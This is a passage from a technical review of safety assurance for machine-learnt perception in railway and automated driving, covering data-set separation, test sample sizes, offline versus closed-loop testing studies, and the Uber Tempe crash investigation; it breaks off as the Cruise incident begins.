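with n as the number of samples. For altitude they report a V of 0.17, which counts as "good" although the divergence is a clear failure. The disagreement seems to come from the arithmetic. When data are close to the expected distribution, D should be about V²/2. For the time until the aircraft are closest in the horizontal system, the reported V of 0.0060 implies a divergence of about 0.00002, but the reported value is 0.0019, roughly a hundred times larger. Dividing V by the square root of 99, one less than the number of bins, would explain the gap. Without that division, the V for altitude would be about 1.7, far above the failure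 limit of 0.4. An assessor should recalculate the values before relying on the more favourable one.

The method examines one parameter at a time, so a railway data set could pass with the right shares of night scenes and crouching people but no one crouching at night. Stefani and colleagues cover combinations in a separate completeness check. They run it second because any data added to correct the proportions would change the combinations.

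### Three data sets and the leaks between them

Developers use two of the three AMLAS data sets, the development data and the internal test data. People independent of the developers collect and manage the third, the verification data. They withhold these images until the model is finished, because developers who saw them earlier could adjust the model to them, even unintentionally.

The verification data also differ in composition. Paterson and colleagues say that these data need not be balanced or complete, and should over-represent realistic cases that are likely to cause trouble. Whoever collects them should think like an adversary. For the road-sign detector, this means extra images at the extremes of each condition and extra images of combinations known to be difficult, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light.

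Leakage occurs when information crosses a boundary it should not. In one form, the training data contain a clue that will be missing when the model is in use. Ashmore and colleagues give the example of patient identifiers, which may have distinctive values for people who already have a diagnosis. A model can learn to recognise the identifier instead of the disease. A railway equivalent would be a test site where people appear on the track only when a certain safety vehicle is parked beside it.

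In another form, nearly identical scenes end up in two data sets. Suppose that a fifth of the verification scenes show the same person at the same place as a training scene, and the model finds all of them. If it misses 1.2% of people in genuinely new scenes, the measured miss rate is

0.8 × 1.2% + 0.2 × 0% = 0.96%,

which appears to meet a 1% limit. Dividing a video at random by frame makes this almost certain, because a frame in one set will have close neighbours in another. Developers should divide by scene, and preferably by location and recording day as well.

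If the independent team shows the developers which verification images the model missed, the developers can use them to improve the model, but those images then no longer provide a fair test of the new version.

### Data at the four levels

The model team works with the data most directly, but each of the other levels controls something that the model team cannot settle alone.

| Level | Training and tuning data | Internal test data | Verification data |
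|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Records where data came from, sets labelling rules, trains labellers | Limits and logs how often developers use them | Appoints independent custodians and controls access |
| Application | ODD states which cells the data must contain | Same cells, with enough cases to compare candidates | Defines a demand and states how often each cell occurs in service |
| Component | Data match the camera, its position and the image processing | Candidates run with the intended image processing | Recordings come from the final sensors, and the delivered version of the network runs on them |
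| Model | Developers fit parameters and choose between candidates | Developers check release candidates | Independent testers check the finished model |

Each row shows what one group must do for all the data, and each column shows what can damage one dataset. If the supplier changes the camera, for example, good records let an assessor find the affected recordings without opening every image. Where the law imposes data-governance duties, the same records can serve both the assessment and those duties.

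*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) explains why the application and component rows need separate checks. People describe an ODD by its weather, road features and traffic, but a network receives pixels or lidar points. An ageing sensor changes those pixels even if the weather and traffic stay the same.

### Properties of the trained model

Ladj and Boussif's "accuracy" corresponds to what Ashmore and colleagues call performance, which should include measures that reflect the system and its environment. Paterson and colleagues suggest plotting misses against false alarms for every candidate that meets the requirements, then choosing one that no other candidate beats on both. The developers record the reason for their choice. On a railway, that reason should come from the application level, where analysts know the consequences of missing a person and of making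 an unnecessary emergency stop.

Developers can also measure how much a score depends on the particular data used. In k-fold cross-validation, they divide the training data into k parts, train k times, holding back a different part for testing each time, and average the errors. If the miss rate is 1% on four parts and 8% on the fifth, they should find out how the fifth differs.

Testers measure robustness by gradually increasing a disturbance and recording the level at which the model stops meeting its requirement. In an example from Paterson and colleagues, the model's score falls below the required 0.90 once an artificial fog level exceeds 0.5, so the model passes if fog never exceeds that level in normal operation. An engineer still has to convert 0.5 into metres of visibility. Formal verification can also prove that no smaller disturbance of this kind changes the model's output for any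 image in the verification set. The proof does not cover other images, and the method takes too much computation for many large industrial networks.

The practical way to measure reusability is to test the reused model on data from the new setting and compare its performance with that of a model trained for that setting from the start. Reusability cannot be inferred from the original model's score. Paterson and colleagues describe a team that starts from a network that already worked in an autonomous lorry, which saves training time because many features of the road are the same. Ashmore and colleagues caution that reuse can also carry over faults.

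Interpretability has no natural unit of measurement. Ashmore and colleagues describe three ways to evaluate it: real users can try the explanations in the application, lay people can test simpler explanations, or formal measures can be used without people. A railway could try the first by showing engineers explanations for some of the detector's results and asking them to predict which new images it will miss. If the explanations don't improve the engineers' predictions, they are of little use for finding faults.

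### What coverage can and cannot establish

During verification, testers can measure coverage of the data, such as the share of ODD cells with enough demands, or coverage of the network, such as the share of neurons that the tests activate. Ashmore and colleagues find no empirical basis for requiring a particular percentage of either. It is not known how much safer a network with 95% coverage is than one with 80%, or whether one threshold could suit all applications.

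Coverage is more useful for finding gaps than for deciding that testing is finished. Testers can make the results easier to act on by listing the conditions of every failure in a table. Ashmore and colleagues describe an approach in which such a table showed that a model failed to recognise white cars driving away on forest roads. A developer can collect images to correct that weakness, and a safety engineer can judge how much it matters. Both would find it harder to use a failure caused by a small change in pixel values.

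### How many demands are enough

Suppose that a detector misses a person with probability p on each demand, and that the demands are independent. The chance that it finds everyone in n demands is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a miss rate of p or higher with 95% confidence, testers need this chance to be at most 5%, which gives

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

The safe.trAIn target of 1% requires 299 demands without a miss. A limit of 0.1%, which is ten times stricter, requires 2,995, about ten times as many.

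A test can allow for misses only if the testers decide how many beforehand. They need 473 demands to support the 1% claim with one miss, and 628 with two. Extending a test only because it has just failed gives the detector extra chances to pass and weakens the stated confidence.

Good detectors often fail the shortest test, which requires 299 demands without a miss. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of passing. At 0.1%, the chance rises to 74%. A supplier that wants to pass reliably must either build a detector much better than the requirement or pay for a longer test.

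Repeated attempts make it more likely that a detector passes by chance. A detector that misses exactly 1% of people has a 5% chance of passing the 299-demand test. If a supplier submits 14 such versions, each tested on new demands, the chance that at least one passes is 51%. The verification team should therefore report every attempt, including those on versions the supplier later withdrew.

On the regional network in Lahneche and colleagues' accident study, the estimated rate was 1.3 obstacles per 1,000 train hours. At that rate, collecting 299 real demands in ordinary service would take about 230,000 train hours, or seven months of operation by every train on the network, and many of the obstacles would be animals and trees. Testers will have to stage most encounters with people, using actors or dummies, or simulate them.

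### Why frames are not demands

A camera recording ten frames a second collects 299 images of a person in half a minute. Misses cluster in successive frames, as they did with the faded stop sign, so these images do not count as 299 independent demands.

Statisticians use a rough correction for such groups:

effective sample = n / [1 + (m − 1)r],

where n is the number of frames, m is the average number per scene and r is the correlation between results within a scene. The Görlitz data set RailGoerl24 has 12,205 frames in 61 scenes, about 200 per scene. Even if every frame contained a person, the effective sample would be about 580 with a correlation of 0.1, 120 with a correlation of 0.5, and 61 if all frames in a scene gave the same result. Only the first would be enough to support a 1% claim, and none would support 0.1%.

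Counting each encounter once is simpler and safer. An encounter counts as a success if the detector, using the finished system's rule for combining frames, reports the person while the train can still stop.

Separate encounters can still be related. If the same three actors cross the same track 299 times on one sunny afternoon, the test mainly measures how well the detector recognises those actors in that place. It is better to vary the people, clothing, postures, locations, seasons and times of day, and the verification team should be able to explain why no single shared feature dominates.

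### When the environment changes

The 299 demands support a claim only about conditions like those the testers sampled. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) similarly ties performance requirements to the distribution of inputs and to a validated ODD from which developers sample the data.

An invented example shows how much the distribution can matter. Suppose a detector misses 0.2% of people by day, 2% at dusk and 6% at night. On a line where 80% of encounters occur by day, 15% at dusk and 5% at night, the overall rate is

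0.80 × 0.2% + 0.15 × 2% + 0.05 × 6% = 0.76%.

The operator then adds evening trains, and the shares become 50%, 25% and 25%. With no change to the software, the network now misses 2.1% of people and fails the 1% target.

If testers have reliable results for each cell, they can calculate the new rate without repeating every test. The same calculation corrects for a verification set that deliberately overrepresents difficult cases. But this works only while the miss rate within each cell stays the same. A scratched lens, a new style of safety vest or a different camera can change that rate, and reweighting the old results will then give the wrong answer. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* notes that machine learning ordinarily assumes a fixed population. A railway has to check that assumption throughout the system's life.

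The calculation is also less certain for cells with few demands. If a cell has 30 demands and no misses, its true miss rate could still be as high as 9.5% at 95% confidence. If that cell then grows to a quarter of encounters, it could contribute almost 2.4 percentage points to the overall miss rate. In that case, the verification team should collect more demands in the cell before the new timetable begins.

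### The Europe's Rail data factory

Few public railway data are available for these checks and tests. The data factory in the European project R2DATO is meant to help companies collect, label, simulate and share such data. In *Development of Data-Factory toolchain and perform ML/AI model training*, Neumaier, Eiselein and colleagues (2025) tested whether the data factory's tools could improve an object detector for railway use.

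The researchers started with Faster R-CNN, a 2015 network design, already trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. They fine-tuned one copy on OSDaR23, recorded in Hamburg, and another on RailGoerl24, recorded in Görlitz. They split the data by scene, which keeps neighbouring frames in the same set. The Hamburg data had 38 scenes for training and 7 for testing, and the Görlitz data had 49 for training and 12 for testing. However, they describe the smaller set as "testing/validation", so there is no separate verification set in the AMLAS sense.

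The main score was mean average precision with a required overlap of 0.75 between the predicted and labelled boxes. Refinement raised it by 181% on the Hamburg scenes and 180% on the Görlitz scenes. The gain for bicycles in Görlitz is much weaker evidence than it looks, because all 298 labelled bicycles come from two very similar video sequences, one with the bicycle standing on the track and one with it lying on the rails. Neumaier and colleagues suggest that the original network may have learned to expect bicycles on roads or beside people, but two sequences are too few to establish that refinement has corrected this.

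In March 2026, they added a test on newer recordings from the German railway company DB. The table gives mean average precision averaged over required overlaps from 0.5 to 0.95.

| Model | People | Trains | Bicycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model | 0.345 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Refined on Hamburg data | 0.281 | 0.027 | – |
| Refined on Görlitz data | 0.356 | – | 0.000 |

The large gains did not carry over to the new data. The Hamburg model became worse at finding people and barely began to find trains, most of which were far away, in the dark and unlike those in its training data. The Görlitz model was slightly better at finding people by this measure, but at a required overlap of 0.5 the general model scored higher, 0.617 to 0.596. The new data contained only two bicycles, so the zeros in the bicycle column mean very little.

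Neumaier and colleagues call the earlier gains "irrefutable evidence" that off-the-shelf models are not good enough for autonomous trains. The general model's failure to find trains supports that conclusion. But the new test also suggests that data from one railway location may not be enough for another, which is a problem for anyone hoping to verify a detector with data from the same recording campaign used to train it.

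Two gaps matter particularly for obstacle detection. The researchers left out Hamburg labels for objects that were more than half hidden, so the result gives no miss rate for a child mostly hidden behind a signal post. On the new recordings, every model also scored zero for people whose boxes covered fewer than 1,024 pixels. With a full-HD camera and a 50-degree field of view, an adult would be that small at about 60 metres, but a train at 100 km/h needs roughly 390 metres to stop. A longer lens would help, but the supplier would need training data recorded with that lens.

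The researchers excluded recordings from the French railway company SNCF because its labellers had followed a different scheme and converting the labels would have taken extensive work. The data would have been usable if the organisations had agreed on labelling rules before collection. Neumaier and colleagues present their work as a demonstration of the tools, not a finished detector, and recommend collecting more data on bad weather and rare events. They do not report misses per encounter, so readers cannot compare the results directly with the 1% target.

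### Learning without a fixed data set

A system trained by reinforcement learning generates its examples as it acts, so it has no fixed collection of images to divide into three. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) adapt AMLAS to this case in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*. Their version, AMLAS-RL, replaces the three data sets with a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan. An independent team writes the verification plan, and the developers do not see it while they build the system.

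The four data requirements still apply, but mostly to the simulator used to train the system. The simulator must reproduce real movement accurately, include the full range of operating conditions, and supply inputs like those of the real sensors. To keep the data balanced, the training plan must make the system explore widely and return to situations where it needs more training.

Imrie and colleagues tried this with a simulated delivery vehicle. The vehicle had to reach its goal before its energy ran out on at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and collide with an obstacle on at most 10% of missions. The developers were satisfied after an internal test of 1,000 trials. The verification team then ran 500 trials with objects in random positions and 250 that started near the obstacle.

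| Result | Requirement | Internal test | Random verification | Start near obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average time in unsafe zones | At most 20 steps | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Collisions | At most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The difficult starts revealed a weakness that the random trials had missed, and Imrie and colleagues advise revising all three plans. This is a good reason to let an independent team choose hard cases.

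Even the random trials are weaker evidence than they appear in the table. With 304 successes in 500 trials, the 95% lower confidence limit is about 57%, so the test does not establish a success rate of at least 60%. If the true rate were 60.8%, testers would need roughly 10,000 trials to have an even chance of showing that it is at least 60%. The second requirement limits the time spent in unsafe zones on each mission, but the team measured the average across missions. That average, 15.5 steps, could occur if half the missions spent 5 steps there and the other half spent 26.

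The verification team also built a mathematical model of the vehicle's behaviour and checked the requirements on it. The results were similar, with 60.4% of missions reaching the goal and 5.8% ending in a collision. The team estimated the model's probabilities from another 5,000 simulated trials, so an error in the simulator would affect this check as well as the others. Independent demands are easy to generate in a simulator because each trial can start with a new random arrangement. However, if the simulator never makes the wheels slip on wet ground, even ten thousand trials cannot show that the real wheels do. Imrie and colleagues plan to repeat the task with a physical robot.

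## Experiments comparing model tests with system tests

Tests on fixed verification images measure a model's answers one at a time. On a moving vehicle, each answer affects what the camera records next. Since 2018, researchers in automated driving have scored models on recorded data (offline or open-loop testing) and then let the same models drive (online or closed-loop testing). Their comparisons indicate how well results at model level predict behaviour at application level.

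### Early steering experiments

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 networks to steer a car in CARLA, an open driving simulator. Each network predicted the steering angle from camera images and route commands, while an expert program set the throttle and brakes. The researchers varied the training data, network design and training method, and tested each network at several points during training. Each driving evaluation consisted of 25 trips. For the main comparison, the researchers used a town and weather absent from the training data, and kept only the half of the results with the lowest error on recorded data.

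With images from one forward-facing camera, the mean squared steering error had an absolute correlation of only 0.39 with the share of trips completed, so it accounted for about 15% of the variation in that share. Two networks had similar errors, but one completed most trips and the other crashed on every trip, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction.

The correlation was stronger with better test data, rising to 0.54 when the recordings included deliberate steering disturbances and to 0.77 when they included images from two side cameras, which resemble what a car records after drifting off course. The true relationship may be somewhat stronger than these figures, because results from 25 trips are noisy. A network that completes half its trips on average will often score 40% or 60%.

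Haq, Shin and colleagues (2019) used pass marks instead in *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks*. They tested two public steering networks, Autumn and Chauffeur, both on recorded images and by having them drive, using the same 50 scenarios in a commercial simulator. The recorded images came from runs driven by the simulator's autopilot. A network passed the recorded test if its average steering error was below 2.5°, and the driving test if it kept the car within about a metre of the lane centre. The two tests gave different results in 44% of scenarios for Autumn and 34% for Chauffeur. In all of these scenarios, the network passed the recorded test and failed the driving test.

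The same team added a third network and used 90 scenarios in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021).

| Network | Passed both | Passed recorded test only | Passed driving test only | Failed both | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 | 46% |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 | 63% |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 | 60% |

Passing the test on recorded data was almost useless for predicting a pass in the driving test. The networks failed 83% of all the driving tests, and 77% of those for which they had passed the recorded test. A failure on recorded data was more informative, since 74 of 76 such cases also failed the driving test.

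Each simulated drive could take 20 to 30 minutes, so the team looked for conditions in which the recorded test would be enough. No rule predicted agreement between the two tests with more than 71% accuracy, and the rules differed between networks. On curved roads, the tests agreed in about 5% of scenarios for Autumn and about 55% for Chauffeur.

### A replication with the opposite result

In *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023) suspected that averaging over a whole drive had hidden the errors that mattered. They retrained the networks Autumn and Chauffeur for a small radio-controlled car and a simulated copy of it. For each network in each setting, they used 18 scenarios in which fog, blur or another image disturbance made the car leave the track, and 18 failure-free scenarios from a single normal lap. They measured the steering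 error only in the three seconds before each failure, and took the correct angle from the most similar training image.

In simulation, the model and driving results now agreed in 94% of cases for Autumn and 100% for Chauffeur. On the physical car, they agreed in 83% and 86% of cases, respectively. When Stocco and colleagues averaged the error over the whole drive, as Haq and colleagues had done, the model test missed 11 of Autumn's 18 simulated failures and 9 of Chauffeur's.

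Both results can be correct, because the studies tested different things. Stocco and colleagues could select the three seconds only once they knew when the car had failed, so their method can explain a failure but not predict one. Ordinary verification data recorded by a competent driver will contain few images from such moments. The image disturbances may also have caused large, sudden errors that are easier to detect than a slow drift.

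Model tests made from failed drives can still reproduce known failures faster than full system tests. *DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recorded the messages between a driving system's modules and used them to rerun the planning module alone. This reproduced the same 658 collisions as the full system tests and cut the time needed to reproduce failures by 44% to 78%. A railway supplier could similarly replay every known failure to a retrained detector before paying for another track trial.

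### Recent planning networks

Many newer networks plan a path for the next few seconds instead of a single steering angle. Developers used to score these plans mainly by displacement error, the distance between the planned path and the one a human drove. The NAVSIM benchmark instead checks each plan against rules:

score = NC × DAC × (5 TTC + 2 C + 5 EP) / 12,

where NC measures avoidance of at-fault collisions, DAC staying on the drivable area, TTC the time to a possible collision, C comfort and EP progress. A plan that causes a serious collision scores zero however well it does on the other measures.

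*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight planners' published NAVSIM scores with their driving scores in Bench2Drive, which runs 220 short routes in CARLA. The rank correlation was 0.90, and both scores put 25 of the 28 pairs of planners in the same order. The correlation between displacement error and driving score was −0.36 across seven planners, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

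The planners differed in network design, sensors and training data, so this was not a controlled experiment. The two correlations share only three planners and use different scoring protocols. With eight planners, a correlation of 0.90 is compatible with a true value from about 0.5 to 0.98. Scores from repeated runs of the same planner can also differ by about five points, which is more than the gap between some planners ranked next to each other.

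Among the individual measures, progress had the highest correlation with the driving score (0.83) and collision avoidance the lowest (0.45). The collision scores ranged only from 97.8 to 99.5, which makes it hard to distinguish the planners. The driving score is also an imperfect measure of safety. Under one of Bench2Drive's two protocols, each penalty for driving too slowly multiplies the score by 0.7 and hitting a pedestrian multiplies it by 0.5, so two slow-driving penalties lower the score slightly more than hitting a pedestrian does. An assessor should therefore ask for collision counts as well as the driving score.

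The planner SafeDrive scored best on all three of NAVSIM's safety measures, but came third in the overall NAVSIM score and fifth in driving. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for cautious driving, but that explanation is uncertain because the protocol behind these scores reports slow driving separately.

Recorded tests are more useful for comparing models of the same design. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), researchers at Waymo, the robotaxi company, varied the computing power used to train one family of models and kept the later fine-tuning budget constant. Failures in closed-loop driving fell as a power law as computing power rose, and the open-loop measures, which use recorded driving, followed a similar trend. According to Wang and colleagues, this relationship between open-loop and closed-loop results does not hold across different designs. After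 checking the relationship in driving tests, a supplier could therefore use recorded tests to screen successive versions of one network, but not to choose between unrelated networks.

Some benchmarks are designed to combine the benefits of both methods. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a test with two four-second stages. Its scores correlated strongly with those from eight-second closed-loop runs, particularly for learned planners. NAVSIM's second version also adds views rendered in advance near the human driver's path. *LaWanle* (2026) points out that a model in this test still never receives a view that its own plan produced.

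Developers can also make a planner worse by training it for a high open-loop score. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) cites closed-loop studies in which such tuning increased progress but reduced the safety margin.

### Why good scores lead to bad driving

Small errors can add up when they are all in the same direction. At 30 km/h, a car that heads 1° too far left for ten seconds ends up almost 1.5 metres off course. If it alternates between 1° left and 1° right in successive frames, it stays nearly straight, even though the average absolute error is also 1°. Haq and colleagues show a drive in which the error was below 1° on every recorded image, yet the car strayed more than 1.5 metres from the lane centre.

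A single error can also put the car in a situation that the training data did not cover. Suppose a network makes a serious error on 0.1% of familiar images and cannot recover from one. In a one-minute drive at ten frames a second, the chance of at least one such error is

1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 45%,

and on average the car spends about a quarter of the drive in the failed state. A network that can recover will do much better with the same score on recorded data. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) accordingly lists recovery among the things that open-loop tests cannot measure, along with accumulating errors and interaction with other road users.

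Displacement error can penalise good decisions too. If the human driver passed a parked van before an oncoming car arrived, a planner that waits behind the van gets a large error, although both choices are safe. In a recording, the oncoming car follows the same path whatever the planner does, so a dangerous cut-in may look harmless.

Later stages can make an error worse. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) explains that a plan may end in the right place but contain intermediate points that the vehicle's controller cannot follow. Smoothing the plans before they reached the controller improved closed-loop driving enough to win a competition. Later stages can also hide errors, for example when a tracker keeps following an object that goes undetected for a few frames. On the physical car used by Stocco and colleagues, the steering error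 exceeded the limit in 9 of 36 failure-free scenarios. In some of these, the network had taken a bend differently from the human driver.

Even robustness can be misleading if testers measure it only on recorded data. *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (2026) describes robots trained with deliberately inaccurate position readings. Among 16 versions of one type of control network, those whose output reacted least to reading errors looked the most robust but succeeded least often when they controlled the robot. The rank correlation between reaction and success was 0.93. The measurement on recorded data therefore predicted success very well once the researchers had calibrated it against real runs, but a tester who assumed that a weaker reaction was better would have chosen the worst network.

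### Weighting errors by their effects

Standard detection scores count a missed pedestrian in front of the car the same as one far behind it. Several proposed measures instead weight errors by their consequences. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) measures how much a detector's errors change the path that a planner chooses. People agreed with this measure more often than with standard scores, but this does not show that it predicts collisions. *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation* (2021) distinguishes between predictions of another road user's path that have the same displacement error but affect the planner differently.

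*Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) gives an example of what the 2020 measure can miss. A car brakes gently behind another vehicle when its detections are correct, but faulty detections change its jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, from −0.72 to −76.4 m/s³. The 2020 measure barely changed, whereas the 2023 measure, which uses the planner's internal costs as well as its final choice, changed sharply.

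More recent proposals focus on braking and collisions. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) weights each error by the effort needed to avoid a collision it causes. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) penalises missed objects that the car could hit and accounts for detection time, but warns that its score cannot guarantee a safe vehicle. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) provides more relevant evidence because it checks its measure against collision rates in closed-loop simulation.

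Weighting steering errors by speed did not improve on the plain absolute error, which had a correlation of 0.61, although Codevilla and colleagues had expected errors at higher speed to matter more. One likely reason is that the expert driver slowed down for turns, so the weighting gave less importance to steering errors where they were most likely to cause a crash. A simpler measure, the share of images on which the error exceeded a tenth of the correct angle, identified the best driver in 10 of 12 comparisons, compared with 6 for squared error.

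Overall, measures that reflect safety seem to predict driving performance better than displacement error does, but the evidence comes from few models and mostly from simulators.

### Can a model be safe by itself?

In AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer a safety question about a model without specifying its context. Their main examples concern misuse. An email that urges someone to open an attachment may be legitimate or fraudulent depending on the attachment, which the model writing the email never receives. To prevent all such fraud, the model would have to refuse to write ordinary emails too. They say the argument applies "less strongly" to many other failures, including accidents, and they exempt content that is harmful however people use it.

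Cullen (2024), in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, replies that some safety measures work best in the model and others in the surrounding system or its deployment. Much of the original essay is compatible with this, since Narayanan and Kapoor do not consider work on models useless. The dispute also covers two fields. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, distinguish "upstream" work on general models, such as studying whether they produce harmful content, from "downstream" safety engineering, which assesses a system in a stated context of use.

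Downstream, engineers can hold a model to requirements that they derive from the system and its environment. The steering limit used by Haq and colleagues is an example. The 2021 extension explains that a car at 30 km/h travels 22.5 metres in 2.7 seconds, a cautious estimate of a driver's reaction time. If it heads in the wrong direction by 2.5°, it moves sideways by

22.5 × sin 2.5° ≈ 1 metre.

Testers can check whether a network stays below 2.5° without putting it in a car, because this is a property of the model. Whether that limit is strict enough for safety depends on the car, the road and the speed. At 60 km/h, the limit would have to be about 1.3°, so a network that had been acceptable might no longer be, even though it hadn't changed.

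The limit also has to be right. In the 2021 experiment, there were 150 scenarios in which the networks met the limit but still left the permitted part of the lane, partly because the limit applies to the average over a whole drive. The calculation behind the limit also treats the steering angle as the car's direction of travel. If the steering angle is that of the front wheels, the car follows a curve and, with 2.7 metres between its axles, would end up about 4 metres off course. Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion therefore holds for driving in one important respect: a model test can support a safety claim only if other evidence shows that its pass mark is adequate for the vehicle.

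### What simulation can show

Most of this evidence comes from simulators, which have their own errors. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes how a simulator that is easier than reality can hide real failures and create false confidence, while one with unrealistic faults can produce false alarms. Stocco and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which 60% of results transferred between virtual and physical tests.

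Realistic images alone do not rule out these problems. In the 2021 steering study, simulated and real images gave similar errors in about 96% of matched sequences for Autumn and Komanda, but only 66% for Chauffeur. Even a close match in steering error would not show that the simulated car responds to its tyres and brakes like a real one. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality and found that only 61 reported more than one type of measure, such as sensor accuracy together with vehicle dynamics or safety outcomes.

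A simulator works well for finding failures, repeating dangerous scenes and comparing versions of a system under identical conditions. Before engineers can use its results as evidence of a real failure rate, they have to compare them with physical tests on the quantities that matter for the claim. For the regional train, these include the distance at which the unit detects a person and the braking distance on wet rails.

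None of these experiments involved a train, where the feedback is more limited. A train cannot steer, so until the obstacle handler requests braking, the detector's output does not change what the camera records. Recordings of a train approaching a person can therefore be a fair test of when the complete detection unit first reports the person, if the speed and sensors match those in service. Once the train brakes, its speed and position depend on the system's earlier outputs, and the rest of the recording no longer applies. Engineers need a closed-loop simulation or a track trial to test whether the train releases its brakes too early.

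## Investigations of accidents and deployed systems

Simulations and track trials cover only the situations that engineers thought of. Accident investigators start from a situation that occurred and work backwards through recordings, design documents and interviews, often as far as the company's management. None of the investigators discussed here used Ladj and Boussif's levels, so assigning their findings to a level takes some judgement.

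### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

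| Seconds before impact | What the car recorded | Main level |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects her about 107 metres ahead and classifies her as a vehicle | Model |
| 5.2 | Lidar reports a new, unknown object and the software predicts that it will stay still | Model and component |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The label switches several times between vehicle and unknown, and the prediction between standing still and driving along the next lane | Model and component |
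| 2.6 | New label, bicycle, again predicted to stay still | Model and component |
| 2.5 | Bicycle, predicted to ride along the next lane | Application |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's path, and the car plans to steer around it | Model and component |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path, and the software suppresses braking for one second | Component and application |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds and the car plans to slow down gradually | Application |
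| 0.02 | The operator takes the steering wheel | Application and organisation |

The wrong labels belong to the model level, but they were dangerous mainly because of the software around the classifier. Whenever an object's label changed, this software stopped using the object's earlier positions, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that the woman was walking across the road. The software also did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. That gap belongs to the application level because it concerns how people behave on the streets where Uber was testing.

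Uber knew that pedestrians cross outside crosswalks, but its requirements for predicting a pedestrian's path did not include this hazard. It trained its operators with motorised dummies that stepped into the road, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely met people crossing this way. The company's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent braking. The delay applied when avoiding a crash would require the car to decelerate at more than 7 m/s², or to increase its deceleration by more than 5 m/s² per second. No alert sounded when the delay began. If the car still could not avoid the crash after the delay, it did not brake hard to soften the impact.

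A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that the seconds lost before the delay mattered more than the delay itself. At 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 72 km/h, about 50 metres from the point of impact, and braking within Uber's own limits would have stopped it in about 42 metres. At 1.2 seconds, it had 22 metres left. The same braking would then have cut the impact speed from 63 km/h to roughly 50 km/h, which might have made the injuries less severe.

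The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking could have been a second layer of protection, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its own system active. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 16 km/h in the other three, although the simulation assumed perfect sensors.

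All these design decisions relied on the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the centre console, and she looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture.

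Several of these organisational weaknesses were documented before the crash. In autumn 2017, Uber had replaced its two-person crews with a single operator, partly to run more cars. It had cabin video of every operator but rarely checked it, even though its checks between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. The division had no safety manager whose only job was to assess the risks of road testing.

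Uber's changes after the crash affected all four levels. The new software kept an object's history when its label changed, accounted for people crossing anywhere and braked without the earlier delay. Uber left Volvo's emergency braking on, put a second person back in the car and began to set up a safety management system. In Uber's simulation of the same crash, the new software classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and stopped in time. This result is encouraging but limited, because the engineers already knew which situation the software had to handle.

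Inattentive drivers have remained a problem. In March 2026, the NTSB published findings on two fatal crashes in which Ford cars using BlueCruise, a hands-free driving system, hit stationary vehicles. According to CNN (2026), neither the drivers nor the automation braked or steered away, and the system meant to detect distraction missed glances away from the road. Ford had automated the supervision that Uber neglected, but this could help only if the system detected distraction.

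### The Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then drove on for about six metres with her underneath. Cruise (2024) released two reports it had commissioned. The engineering consultancy Exponent examined the technical causes, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what Cruise told regulators.

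| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
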